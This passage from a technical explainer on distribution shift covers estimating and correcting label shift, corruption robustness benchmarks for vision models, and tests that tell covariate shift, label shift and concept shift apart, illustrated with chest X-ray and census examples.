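Starting with the natural mix and moving gradually to a balanced one worked better. It raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 10.8% to 13.5%, with a gain in all three seeds. Overall accuracy was 40.0%, too close to the original 39.7% to count as an improvement. Changing the sampling could do little for classes with only five pictures.

### What steady accuracy can hide

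Even when accuracy holds, a classifier can become much less useful. Suppose a test for a disease has a recall of 90% for patients who have it and 90% for those who do not. By the label-shift rule, its accuracy is 90% at any prevalence. Among 10,000 patients:

| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |
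| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falls sharply because healthy patients now greatly outnumber sick ones. A 10% error rate among the healthy therefore produces far more false alarms than there are sick patients. At the lower prevalence, calling everyone healthy would be 99% accurate but would miss every sick patient. The KL divergence between the two populations' label distributions is 0.64 nats.

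*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano et al., 2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that doctors monitor by endoscopy. Such changes are rare, and the organisers expected about one image in 101 to show them. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of cases, the winning system had a precision of 32% on the full test set, where 12% of images showed these changes. When the organisers resampled the test set to have 100 images without the changes for each image with them, the system's precision fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every correct one, and none of the 11 teams reached 4%.

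The change in prevalence explains almost all of this. A precision of 32% implies that the system flagged about 27% of harmless images. At 100:1, the same rate gives a precision of 3.3%. Accuracy would fall only from about 75% to 73%.

A model can also have high accuracy but poor recall for the rare class. One team in the competition reported 97.25% accuracy on images held back from training, but its model's recall for diseased images was 66%. Labelling every image harmless would have been about 95% accurate.

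Changed class frequencies also affect predicted probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the images it gives an 80% chance of pneumonia do show pneumonia. In the earlier example where X-rays resemble their true class 80% of the time, a classifier trained on balanced data still gives an 80% chance of pneumonia to X-rays that resemble pneumonia at the second hospital, though the correct figure is 67%. Its accuracy is still 80%, but a doctor who relies on the probabilities will overestimate the risk.

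*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* found that, in 30 medical tasks, calibration generally got worse as the class mix moved away from the balanced one used in development. Decision thresholds tuned on the development data were also no longer the best. Few researchers seem to check for this. Of 53 papers that used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibrating the model.

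### Estimating the new class frequencies

A hospital can often correct these problems if it knows its own class frequencies, which may be available from medical records or epidemiological studies. Otherwise, it has to estimate them from unlabelled images.

Counting the classifier's predictions does not give the true class frequencies, because some predictions are wrong. If the classifier is right 80% of the time in every class, the count gives 59% normal X-rays instead of 70%. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) introduced a correction for this to modern machine learning in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. They later learned that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in the 1960s.

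It relies on the confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each label to each true class. Under label shift these rates are the same at both hospitals, so

share predicted as class i = Σ_j (rate at which class j gets label i) × Q(j)

The first hospital's labelled data supply the rates, and the second hospital's unlabelled images supply the shares on the left. That leaves one equation per class, with the frequencies Q(j) as the unknowns. In the example, a class with frequency Q(j) accounts for 0.8 × Q(j) + 0.1 × (1 − Q(j)) of the predictions, so

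Q(j) = (predicted share − 0.1) / 0.7

The second hospital's predicted shares are 59%, 24% and 17%. The formula turns them into 70%, 20% and 10%, which are the true frequencies.

Lipton and colleagues need three assumptions:

- The images within each class have not changed.
- Every class at the second hospital also occurs in the training data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible, so that different class mixes always give different predicted shares.

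The last condition fails if, for example, the classifier never predicts a rare class. Merging that class with another or using the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of its predicted labels can solve the problem.

The classifier does not have to be accurate or calibrated, but a poor one makes the estimate noisy. Dividing by 0.7 multiplies any sampling error in the predicted shares by about 1.4. For a classifier that is right 40% of the time, the divisor is 0.1, so the error is multiplied by 10. With 100 X-rays from the second hospital and the 80% classifier, the estimated share of normal X-rays would be 70%, plus or minus about 14 points, even if the confusion matrix were known exactly. Some estimates can be negative, and Lipton and colleagues set those to zero.

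In *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, Li, Han and Ma (2026) ignored this uncertainty and used estimated class frequencies to build sets of labels that should contain the correct one 90% of the time. With 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled examples, the sets contained it less often than that, even though the estimates were right on average. Their remedy starts with a confidence interval for each entry of the confusion matrix and each predicted share, then keeps every combination of class ratios Q(y)/P(y) that is consistent with all the intervals. Linear programming finds the smallest and largest possible ratio for each class. Li and colleagues prove that these ranges are never wider than those from an earlier method based on solving the equations directly.

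The main alternative to the confusion-matrix approach is a maximum-likelihood method, and *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares the two. The method starts with a guess at the new class frequencies, adjusts each image's predicted probabilities to fit that guess, and averages the adjusted probabilities to get a new guess. It repeats these steps until the guess barely changes.

This method depends heavily on calibration. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, using 50 random class mixes at each level of severity. For the most severe shifts, with 2,500 labelled images for calibration, the mean squared error in the class ratios was:

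| Method | Uncalibrated classifier | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Counting predictions | 0.0501 | not tested |
| Confusion matrix, regularised | 0.0053 | 0.0041 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.0141 | 0.0009 |

The calibration step, called vector scaling, adjusts each class's score separately. Zhang and colleagues' own method begins with the most confident predictions and updates the class frequencies one image at a time. Its error in the same test was 0.0008.

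### Correcting the predictions

Once the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule gives the corrected probabilities. Let w_y = Q(y)/P(y) be the class ratio. Then

Q(y|x) = w_y P(y|x) / Σ_k w_k P(k|x)

For the second hospital, the ratios are 2.1 for normal, 0.6 for pneumonia and 0.3 for other diseases. An X-ray that resembles pneumonia starts with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. Multiplying by the ratios gives 0.21, 0.48 and 0.03, and dividing by their sum gives 29%, 67% and 4%. The probability of pneumonia is now correct, but pneumonia is still the most likely label.

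No label changes in this example, so accuracy stays at 80%. A label changes only if the ratio for another class, divided by the ratio for the predicted class, is greater than the classifier's original odds for the predicted class over the other. For an X-ray that resembles another disease, the original odds are 8 to 1 for that disease over "normal", while the ratio for "normal" is only 7 times the ratio for the disease.

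With a mix of 80/15/5, the ratios favour "normal" by 16 to 1, and every X-ray that resembles another disease is labelled "normal". Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but recall for other diseases falls from 80% to zero. This rule is best if all mistakes are equally bad, but in medicine they seldom are.

To avoid this, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* recommends giving each kind of mistake a penalty and choosing the label with the lowest expected penalty. In the 80/15/5 example, if missing another disease is more than twice as bad as any other mistake, the best label for these X-rays is still "other disease".

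Tests of the correction have had mixed results. In the medical tasks with two classes, recalibrating with the new class frequencies cut the error rate by 25% on average. The simulated hospitals knew these frequencies, but the benefit remained when the researchers added small errors to the frequencies.

Zhang and colleagues found much less benefit on CIFAR-10. Under the most extreme shifts, accuracy rose slightly but the average recall over all classes dropped significantly, the same trade-off as in the 80/15/5 example. Under milder shifts, accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that current ways of adapting classifiers are "not consistently effective". One likely reason for the smaller benefit is that the correction only changes the labels of images the classifier is uncertain about, and an accurate classifier is uncertain about few clear photographs.

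The largest comparison, *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023), also allowed the data within each class to change somewhat. It used 560 pairs of training and deployment sets, built from 14 collections of images, text and tables, to test methods that adapt a classifier using unlabelled deployment data. When class frequencies changed severely, most of these methods did worse than a classifier with no adaptation. Rebalancing the data during adaptation and then applying Bayes' rule with estimated class frequencies often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 points. When class frequencies had not changed, the two corrections together changed accuracy by less than half a point, though the Bayes step alone slightly reduced accuracy for some methods.

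Correcting for changed class frequencies is most useful when the change is large. Lipton and colleagues advise testing for a shift first, because estimation errors can make an accurate classifier worse. They also recommend a balanced training set when one is possible and the expected class mix is unknown, because the estimates get worse as the class ratios grow.

The greater danger is that the images have changed too. Suppose the second hospital has the same balanced mix as the first, but its scanner's grain makes the classifier label 30% of normal X-rays as pneumonia instead of 10%. The predicted share of pneumonia rises from 33% to 40%. The confusion-matrix formula gives a pneumonia rate of 43%, and correcting for this nonexistent increase would make the classifier label even more X-rays as pneumonia. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that applying a label-shift correction when the images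 have changed can badly harm calibration.

Real-world changes in prevalence often come with other changes. Garg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, the ages of patients and the virus.

A hospital that later learns some of the true diagnoses can use them to check its correction. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) provides a test that compares a proposed correction with labelled outcomes as they arrive. The hospital can look at the result at any time without raising the risk of a false confirmation. The test can confirm that a correction fits the incoming data, but it does not estimate how much the class frequencies have changed.

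## When changed inputs or changed labelling rules reduce accuracy

A change in class frequencies alone leaves a classifier's recall for each class unchanged. Noise and other changes to the inputs can lower recall, and enough noise can make a classifier no better than guessing. A change in the labelling rule can reduce accuracy even more, because it can make previously correct answers wrong even when the inputs stay the same.

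### Three ways that noise causes errors

Noise can push examples across the model's decision boundary when a different boundary would classify them more accurately. It can also change the features the model relies on or erase the information that distinguishes the classes. Training on noisy data can move the boundary or teach the model features that noise affects less, but it cannot recover erased information.

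Let A be the model's accuracy and A* the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on the same data. Then

loss of accuracy = (fall in A*) + (growth in the gap A* − A)

The fall in A* is the accuracy lost to erased information, and training could in principle recover the rest of the lost accuracy. Noise that does not depend on the label cannot raise A*, because anyone with the clean images could add the noise and then use the best classifier for noisy images.

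Suppose a classifier diagnoses each X-ray from two independent measurements. Both are normally distributed with variance 0.5, around −1 for healthy lungs and +1 for diseased lungs. If the classes are equally common, the best rule is to average the two and check the sign, which is right 97.7% of the time. A new scanner then adds noise in one of two ways:

| Added noise | Joint KL (nats) | Accuracy without retraining | Best possible accuracy |
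|---|---|---|---|
| variance 3 on one measurement | 2.03 | 84.1% | 93.5% |
| variance 1.5 on each measurement | 1.61 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The classifier loses 13.6 points of accuracy whether the noise affects one measurement or both. Noise in one measurement produces the larger KL divergence, but retraining would recover 9.3 of those points by giving the clean measurement seven times as much weight as the noisy one. If the noise affects both, averaging them is still the best rule, so retraining recovers nothing.

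Neural networks compute their own features, layer by layer, and a corrupted image can disturb those features. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the disturbance in ResNet-18, a small image network, by dividing the change in each internal feature by the change in the image. Under both noise and fog, the share of steady features was high in the early layers and shrank in the deeper ones. They then switched off either the steadier or the less steady half of the channels in the first stage, and trained a new final layer on clean images. Networks that kept the steadier half lost less accuracy on corrupted images, and this held for 15 kinds of corruption. The result suggests that unstable features cause errors.

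It is harder to establish that information has been erased. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations, leaves out the strongest image noise because it often hides the object. But a classifier may still find a signal in an image that people cannot read. A better test is to train a classifier on corrupted images, since the accuracy it reaches is a lower limit on A*. Khorasani and colleagues' classifiers were right on 98% of noisy images after training on equally noisy ones, which means the noise had erased very little of the information needed to classify them.

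### ImageNet-C and its severity levels

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became a standard test of how well networks classify damaged images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The tested networks should not have trained on these corruptions.

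The score for each corruption is

corruption error = (model's error rates, summed over five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed over the same five)

Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, hides an object more often than a change in brightness does. ResNet-50, the network that Khorasani and colleagues later used, had a corruption error of 57% for brightness, 89% for frosted-glass blur, and 76.7% on average.

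Most of this improvement over AlexNet came from ResNet-50's better accuracy on clean images. If we count only the errors that corruption adds, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

Different kinds of noise at the same severity level can reduce accuracy by different amounts. In *SwordBench*'s tests, Gaussian noise visibly lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, starting at level 3. Shot noise, the graininess of images taken in dim light, did so only starting at level 4.

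Each corruption has its own severity scale, so level 3 fog and level 3 noise may have different KL divergences. Corruption benchmarks can therefore show that the kind of corruption affects accuracy at a given severity level, but they can't show that it does so at a given KL.

### Results for recent vision models

Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Their main comparison covers nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. It uses 42 corruptions at three severities and seven on/off changes, such as flipping the image. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in points, for two model families on 869 multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called MMBench:

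| Corruption | Qwen3-VL, low severity | Qwen3-VL, high | InternVL3.5, low | InternVL3.5, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (a resizing step) | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Solarizing (inverting bright tones) | 5.5 | 9.0 | 6.9 | 12.9 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
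| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

At high severity, the accuracy loss ranged from under one point for JPEG compression to about 30 points for upsampling. Glass blur reduced accuracy more at low severity than at high severity. Saxena and colleagues suspect that shape distortions are so harmful because they misalign the small patches in which these models process images, but they did not test this explanation.

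Accuracy fell by at most one point in 304 of the 378 combinations of a model and a low-severity corruption. At high severity, it fell that little in 94 combinations.

Turning the image upside down lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average, more than 39 of the 42 high-severity corruptions did. A flip erases no information, because a second flip restores the image, so training on flipped images could in principle recover whatever part of the loss is due to the model. Part of the loss may instead come from the answer key, because flipping an image changes the correct answer to a question about what is at the top. Inverting the colours, which lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, likewise changes the correct answers to questions about colour.

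Corrupting an input can't reduce a model's accuracy much if the model hardly uses that input. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder benchmark of exam-style questions. On MMMU-Pro, the smallest Qwen model did slightly better on average with corrupted images than with clean ones.

Upsampling at high severity was the most harmful change for every model on MMBench, but the order of the other corruptions depended on the model. At high severity, Gemma 3 lost 12.9 points to shot noise, 11.4 to pixelation and 10.1 to solarizing. The Qwen models showed the reverse order, losing 5.1 points to shot noise, 6.1 to pixelation and 9.0 to solarizing. With 869 questions, a gap of a point or two for a single model could be chance, but the contrast between the two families is too large to be chance. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*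 (2026) cites a comparison of 84 CLIP models in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the design of the image encoder.

Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, can also change the ranking. Yang and colleagues compared two forms of it on ImageNet-C and on a second benchmark with different corruptions. TrivialAugment applies a random transformation to each image, and Mixup blends pairs of images. A lower corruption error is better:

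| Augmentation | ImageNet-C | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 |

TrivialAugment did slightly better on ImageNet-C and clearly worse on the other benchmark. Training can therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to corruption, but a method that works for one set of corruptions may not work for another. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an earlier study in which networks trained on one type of blur did not generalize to other types.

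Corruptions also differ in how quickly error rises as they become more severe. *CrowdCC* (2026) tested models that count people in crowds on 23 corruptions, and average error rose with severity for all of them. When the distant part of the scene was out of focus, error rose by 18% at the lightest setting and 182% at the strongest. Error rose much less steeply for several other corruptions.

These comparisons depend on the test questions as well as the corruptions. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of 23 open models on video, defocus and objects seen through glass caused the largest losses, but each corruption was applied to different videos, so swapping the videos between corruptions might change the order. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that broad benchmarks can include many questions whose answers barely change under any corruption.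 Such questions make the average loss look smaller.

### Population changes that do little harm

The inputs can also change because the population is different, without any damage to individual inputs. Under covariate shift, for example if the second hospital only has older patients, the probability a(x) that the classifier is right about image x stays the same, so

accuracy under Q − accuracy under P = E_P[ (r(x) − 1) × a(x) ] = Cov_P( r(x), a(x) )

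where r(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the density ratio and Cov_P is the covariance under the training distribution. The second step holds because r averages to 1 under P. Accuracy falls if the images that become more common are ones the classifier tends to get wrong. If r and a are uncorrelated, accuracy stays the same, however large the KL divergence is.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) trained a model on census records of people under 50 and used it to predict the incomes of people aged 50 or over. The model produced sets of labels meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. The share of sets containing the correct label fell by only 1.4 points. This share measures coverage, not accuracy, but the result shows that a large change in age can leave a model's reliability almost intact.

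A population change can also reduce accuracy. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used California census records to create a shift in age, with people aged 25 or under making up 80% of the training data and 20% of the deployment data. A model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 lost 11.2 percentage points of accuracy.

If the records within each age group kept the same distribution, r is 4 for the older group and ¼ for the younger one. The joint KL is then 0.8 ln 4 + 0.2 ln ¼ = 0.83 nats, all of it from the change in inputs. Moving 60% of the data from one group to the other changes accuracy by 0.6 times the difference between the groups' accuracies, so the model must have been about 18.7 points more accurate for younger people. If it had been equally accurate for both groups, the same 0.83 nats would not have changed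 its overall accuracy.

### Changed labelling rules in tabular data

Concept shift is less likely with images, unless the labelling is careless, because people usually label images by looking at them. It is more likely with tables of personal or business records because they often omit something that affects the outcome.

Let u be a variable missing from the table. Then

P(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x, u) P(u|x)

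If u becomes more or less common among people with the same record x, P(y|x) changes, even if P(y|x, u) does not. For example, suppose that among people with the same age, education and job, 70% of fluent English speakers earn at least $50,000, compared with 30% of others. In a state where 90% of these people are fluent, 66% earn that much, so the best prediction is "yes". In a place where 20% are fluent, only 38% earn that much, so a model that keeps predicting "yes" is right 38% of the time.

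Liu and colleagues examined this problem in WhyShift, a benchmark with five datasets. Three come from the US census and cover income, moving house and public health insurance. The other two cover road accidents and taxi journeys. For each pair of training and deployment data, they took their best XGBoost model, a widely used type of decision-tree model, and divided its loss of accuracy between changed inputs and changed labelling. They used the method from *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). Their seven main examples were:

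| Prediction | Training data → deployment data | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
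| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of at least $50,000 | younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Changed labelling rules accounted for most of the accuracy loss in all five shifts between places. They mattered much less in the shift over time in New York, and not at all in the artificial shift in age.

Liu and colleagues chose these seven examples to cover a wide range, so the examples do not show how common concept shift is. The paper also covers 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In the introduction, the researchers attribute the loss mainly to changed labelling in 80% of these pairs, but in a later section they put the share at 87.2%. Both figures cover only harmful shifts, and the share might be quite different among pairs that lost little accuracy.

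The group's later, expanded study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025), covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changed labelling was still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones.

Retraining on more of the original data cannot reveal a new labelling rule. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) notes that the source data "may provide little insight on the target distribution". A single model may also be unable to fit both the source and the target. If the same record should lead to "yes" in California and "no" in Puerto Rico, a model that cannot tell the two places apart must make avoidable errors in one of them.

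One remedy is to record the missing variable. Liu and colleagues found that the California model disagreed most with a Puerto Rico model about college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. They suspected that language was a factor and added each person's English proficiency from the census database. This reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it made no significant difference when they used the model in South Dakota.

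Another remedy is to collect labels where the model will be used. Adding 250 labelled records from the group with the largest disagreement improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random ones. Similarly, a hospital could have experts check the kinds of X-ray for which it suspects diagnostic practice differs.

### Why input divergence misses changed labelling

A detector that compares only inputs estimates KL(x), but changed labelling contributes only to the other part of the joint KL, KL(y|x). In the English-fluency example, the same record could be equally common in both places. It would then add nothing to KL(x), but its label probabilities differ by

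0.38 ln(0.38/0.66) + 0.62 ln(0.62/0.34) = 0.16 nats

A larger sample of unlabelled records would not help detect the change, because the true KL(x) is zero if every record behaves this way. That requires labels or a measurement of the missing variable.

Lee's paper compares models that faced the same change in inputs. It uses SALT, a collection of supply-chain records, with eight tasks such as predicting which plant will supply an item. The models were trained on records from before February 2020, validated on records from February to July 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and tested on later records.

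Lee measured the input shift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in two samples, and averaged it over the features. Label shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between class frequencies:

| Task | Mean KS of inputs | Label divergence | Test accuracy minus validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant, per item | 0.86 | 0.144 | −8.7 |
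| Shipping point, per item | 0.86 | 0.152 | +13.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 0.86 | 0.140 | +63.4 |
| Sales office, per sale | 0.50 | 0.026 | −0.2 |
| Sales group, per sale | 0.50 | 0.330 | +1.0 |
| Payment terms, per sale | 0.50 | 0.078 | +4.0 |
| Delivery terms, per sale | 0.50 | 0.085 | +7.6 |
| Shipping conditions, per sale | 0.50 | 0.083 | +11.9 |

Lee labels the last column "Acc Drop" but defines it as test accuracy minus validation accuracy, so a plus sign means a gain. Lee also describes the +11.9 as an improvement in the text. However, the four tasks Lee identifies as having concept shift are the four with the largest positive values, which would make more sense if those values were losses.

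Another of Lee's tables gives some support to the stated definition for the three per-item tasks. It lists a score that sums the predicted probabilities from the most likely class down to the correct one, so the score tends to be lower when the correct class ranks near the top. From calibration to test data, the average score rose for plant and fell for the other two tasks, which fits a loss of accuracy for plant and gains for the others. This evidence comes from a single run, and the score also depends on the model's confidence.

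By the stated definition, plant lost 8.7 points, while shipping point gained 13.1 and delivery terms gained 63.4. If the signs were reversed, the gains and losses would swap, but the per-item tasks would still differ by up to 72 points.

The KS values are necessarily equal because tasks at the same level use the same features and records. They also look unreliable. Lee gives a KS of 1 for the sales-organisation code, which would mean no code appears in both the training and test periods, but reports elsewhere that 61% of the distinct codes appear in both. The KS statistic also compares training data with test data, while the accuracy column starts from validation data.

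None of this affects the comparison within each level. Any measure of the inputs alone, including a perfect estimate of KL(x), would give the same value for all three per-item tasks. Their label divergences are also nearly the same, ranging from 0.140 to 0.152. The outcomes could differ because the labelling changed or because the models make their mistakes on different records, and the table is not enough to separate these causes.

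## Finding out which kind of shift has occurred

The harm a shift does and the way to repair it depend on what has changed. A hospital with labelled X-rays from both sites can test each part of the KL divergence separately. If the new X-rays have no labels, it can often tell a change in prevalence from a change of scanner, but it cannot detect a change in how doctors label a given image.

### With labels from both distributions

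Maia Polo and colleagues built DetectShift, a method for cases where both datasets have labels. It estimates KL(x, y), KL(x), KL(y), KL(x|y) and KL(y|x). It uses classifier-based density ratios to estimate the joint term, KL(x, y), and KL(x), and class frequencies to estimate KL(y). By the chain rule, subtracting KL(y) from the joint term gives KL(x|y), and subtracting KL(x) from it gives KL(y|x).

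Suppose the second hospital has the 70/20/10 mix and its scanner also adds grain. Its X-rays resemble their true class 70% of the time, down from 80%, and each of the other classes 15% of the time. If x records only which class an X-ray resembles, the true values are:

| Quantity | Value (nats) |
|---|---|
| KL(x, y) | 0.325 |
| KL(x) | 0.089 |
| KL(y) | 0.297 |
| KL(x\|y) | 0.325 − 0.297 = 0.028 |
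| KL(y\|x) | 0.325 − 0.089 = 0.236 |

The grain contributes only 0.028 nats, which is the difference between the joint KL and KL(y), both much larger. Even if the density ratios were known exactly, estimates from 300 of the second hospital's X-rays would have standard errors of 0.043 for the joint KL and 0.041 for KL(y). If the two estimates came from different X-rays, their difference would have a standard error of 0.059, about twice the grain's contribution. DetectShift uses the same X-rays for both estimates, which cancels most of this error and reduces it to 0.014.

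A separate classifier produces each fitted density ratio, so errors in the ratios don't cancel in the same way. The estimated difference can even be negative. The problem is worst for raw images, where the joint KL may be in the thousands of nats and an error of 0.1% would hide any plausible change in labelling.

DetectShift therefore tests each quantity as well as estimating it. Each test compares the estimate with many others from altered data in which the quantity should be zero. The p-value formula is the one for the permutation test described earlier, but the alteration depends on the quantity:

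- For KL(x, y), KL(x) and KL(y), shuffle the record of which hospital each example came from.
- For KL(x|y), shuffle it only among examples of the same class, which preserves any difference in class frequencies.
- For KL(y|x), fit a model of the label probabilities given the image, using labelled data from both hospitals. Then replace each label from the second hospital with a random draw from that model.

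The last test needs a model because two images are almost never identical, so there are no matching groups to shuffle within.

A poor density-ratio classifier makes these tests less sensitive but does not cause extra false alarms, because the same classifier scores the real and the altered data. The exception is the KL(y|x) test, whose false-alarm rate also depends on the label model. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that this rate is at most the chosen level plus the average total variation distance between the modelled and true joint distributions of all the test set's labels. This guarantee can be weak. If the model gives a 50% chance of disease to each of 1,000 images for which the true chance is 52%, the distance is about 0.47, so a nominal 5% test is only guaranteed a false-alarm rate of at most 52%.

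### Reading the five results together

A single significant result can be misleading. In one experiment, researchers divided photographs and product reviews into two sets with different class frequencies but the same distribution of examples within each class. DetectShift found changes in the joint distribution, in x, in y and in y|x, but not in x|y. The change in y|x was real, for the same reason that the chance that an X-ray resembling pneumonia showed the disease fell from 80% to 67%. Someone who ran only the y|x test might conclude that the labelling rule had changed and pay for new labels. Because x|y did not change, the results point to label shift, which is much cheaper to correct.

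Handwritten digits showed the opposite pattern when the training data came from MNIST and the deployment data mixed in up to 50% USPS digits. DetectShift found changes in x and x|y but not in y or y|x, which suggests covariate shift. The researchers then used importance weighting, which retrains the model with each training example weighted by its density ratio q(x)/p(x), and the model's predictions improved. Each test set had only about 310 digits, so not finding a change in y|x was weak evidence on its own, but the improvement after reweighting supports the diagnosis of covariate shift.

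The parts can also change at different times. In Brazilian credit records from August 2019 to May 2020, the inputs drifted from the start. From February 2020, changes in y and y|x made up a larger share of the total shift. The label recorded whether a customer fell 30 days behind on a payment in the next three months, so the February labels already covered the start of the pandemic. Maia Polo and colleagues suspect that the longer payment terms and lower interest rates banks introduced to help customers changed who fell behind.

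### Without labels from deployment

New X-rays usually arrive without confirmed diagnoses. Roschewitz and colleagues designed a procedure for this case that chooses between prevalence shift, covariate shift and a mixture of the two:

1. Compare the classifier's outputs on the new images with its outputs on a reference set, using a KS test for each class's predicted probabilities.
2. Compare the images themselves. A separate network turns each image into features, and a permutation test based on MMD compares the two sets of features. If no test in steps 1 and 2 is significant after a correction for multiple testing, stop here.
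3. Estimate the new class frequencies from the classifier's outputs.
4. Resample the reference set to match those frequencies.
5. Repeat the feature test. If the difference is no longer significant, the diagnosis is prevalence shift.
6. If the difference remains, the images within the classes have changed. Repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling and now match, the diagnosis is a mixed shift. Otherwise it is covariate shift alone.

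The procedure needs both kinds of test because they detect different changes. Output tests were better at detecting changes in prevalence, which directly alter how often the classifier predicts each class. But with 250 mammography exams, the output test detected only 25% of scanner shifts, while the feature tests detected at least 80%, except for one that used a network with random weights. For chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women.

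Features from networks trained on unlabeled images were better for detecting subtle changes than the diagnostic classifier's own features, which mostly encode what matters for the diagnosis. Even a network trained on ordinary photographs worked well, so a hospital may not need to train its own feature network.

The researchers tested the whole procedure on two collections of chest X-rays (RSNA Pneumonia and PadChest), mammograms from six scanners (EMBED), and retinal photographs from three sources (RETINA). They created shifts by resampling real images, with 200 repetitions for each setting:

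| True shift | New images | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% on average |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% on average |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 exams for EMBED) | 89% on average |
| Proportion of women and prevalence | 1,000 | RSNA 97%, PadChest 75% |
| Scanner or image source and prevalence | 1,000 | RETINA 100%, EMBED 79%, PadChest 77% |

These are good results for a method that needs no new labels, but the true answer was always one of the three the procedure could choose from. It cannot diagnose changed labelling. It also groups new scanners with new kinds of patient, and the researchers suggest using patient records to tell the two apart.

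Step 3 also has a weakness, because its estimate of the new class frequencies assumes that the images within each class have not changed. In the earlier example, prevalence is still balanced but grain makes the classifier label 30% of normal X-rays as pneumonia. The estimated mix is then 24% normal, 43% pneumonia and 33% other diseases, and resampling the reference set to that mix makes the predicted class shares match exactly. The feature test would probably still detect the grain, so the diagnosis could be a mixed shift even though prevalence never changed. The KS tests might detect a remaining difference because they compare whole distributions of predicted probabilities, but this isn't guaranteed.

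### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Some of these ambiguities would remain even with unlimited unlabelled data. Return to the example without grain, where 59% of the second hospital's X-rays resemble normal lungs, 24% pneumonia and 17% other diseases. Two different changes would produce exactly these images:

| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Normal / pneumonia / other (%) | 70 / 20 / 10 | 51 / 27 / 22 |
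| Chance that an X-ray resembling pneumonia is pneumonia | 67% | 80% |
| Classifier's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Correct response | recalibrate | leave the probabilities alone |

The distribution of x is the same in both columns, so telling the two kinds of shift apart requires labels as well as images, but a few labels are enough. If label shift has occurred, each labelled X-ray adds an average of 0.153 nats of evidence for it, which is the value of KL(y|x) in the original example. Twenty labels would typically give odds of about 21 to 1 in favour of label shift.

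*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that without an assumption about the kind of shift, it is not feasible to meaningfully predict the new labels, or even how common each class is. A method that works without those labels therefore relies on such an assumption, and the user should know what it is.

The most dangerous shift for a detector to miss is a change in the labelling rule. For one test in *When to Trust a PFN*, the researchers permuted the class labels of tabular data and left the inputs alone. Accuracy collapsed, but their detector generally raised no more alarms than it did without a shift. It appeared to detect the change on one dataset, Covertype, but only because the sampling method had slightly altered the inputs.

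### Dividing a loss of accuracy

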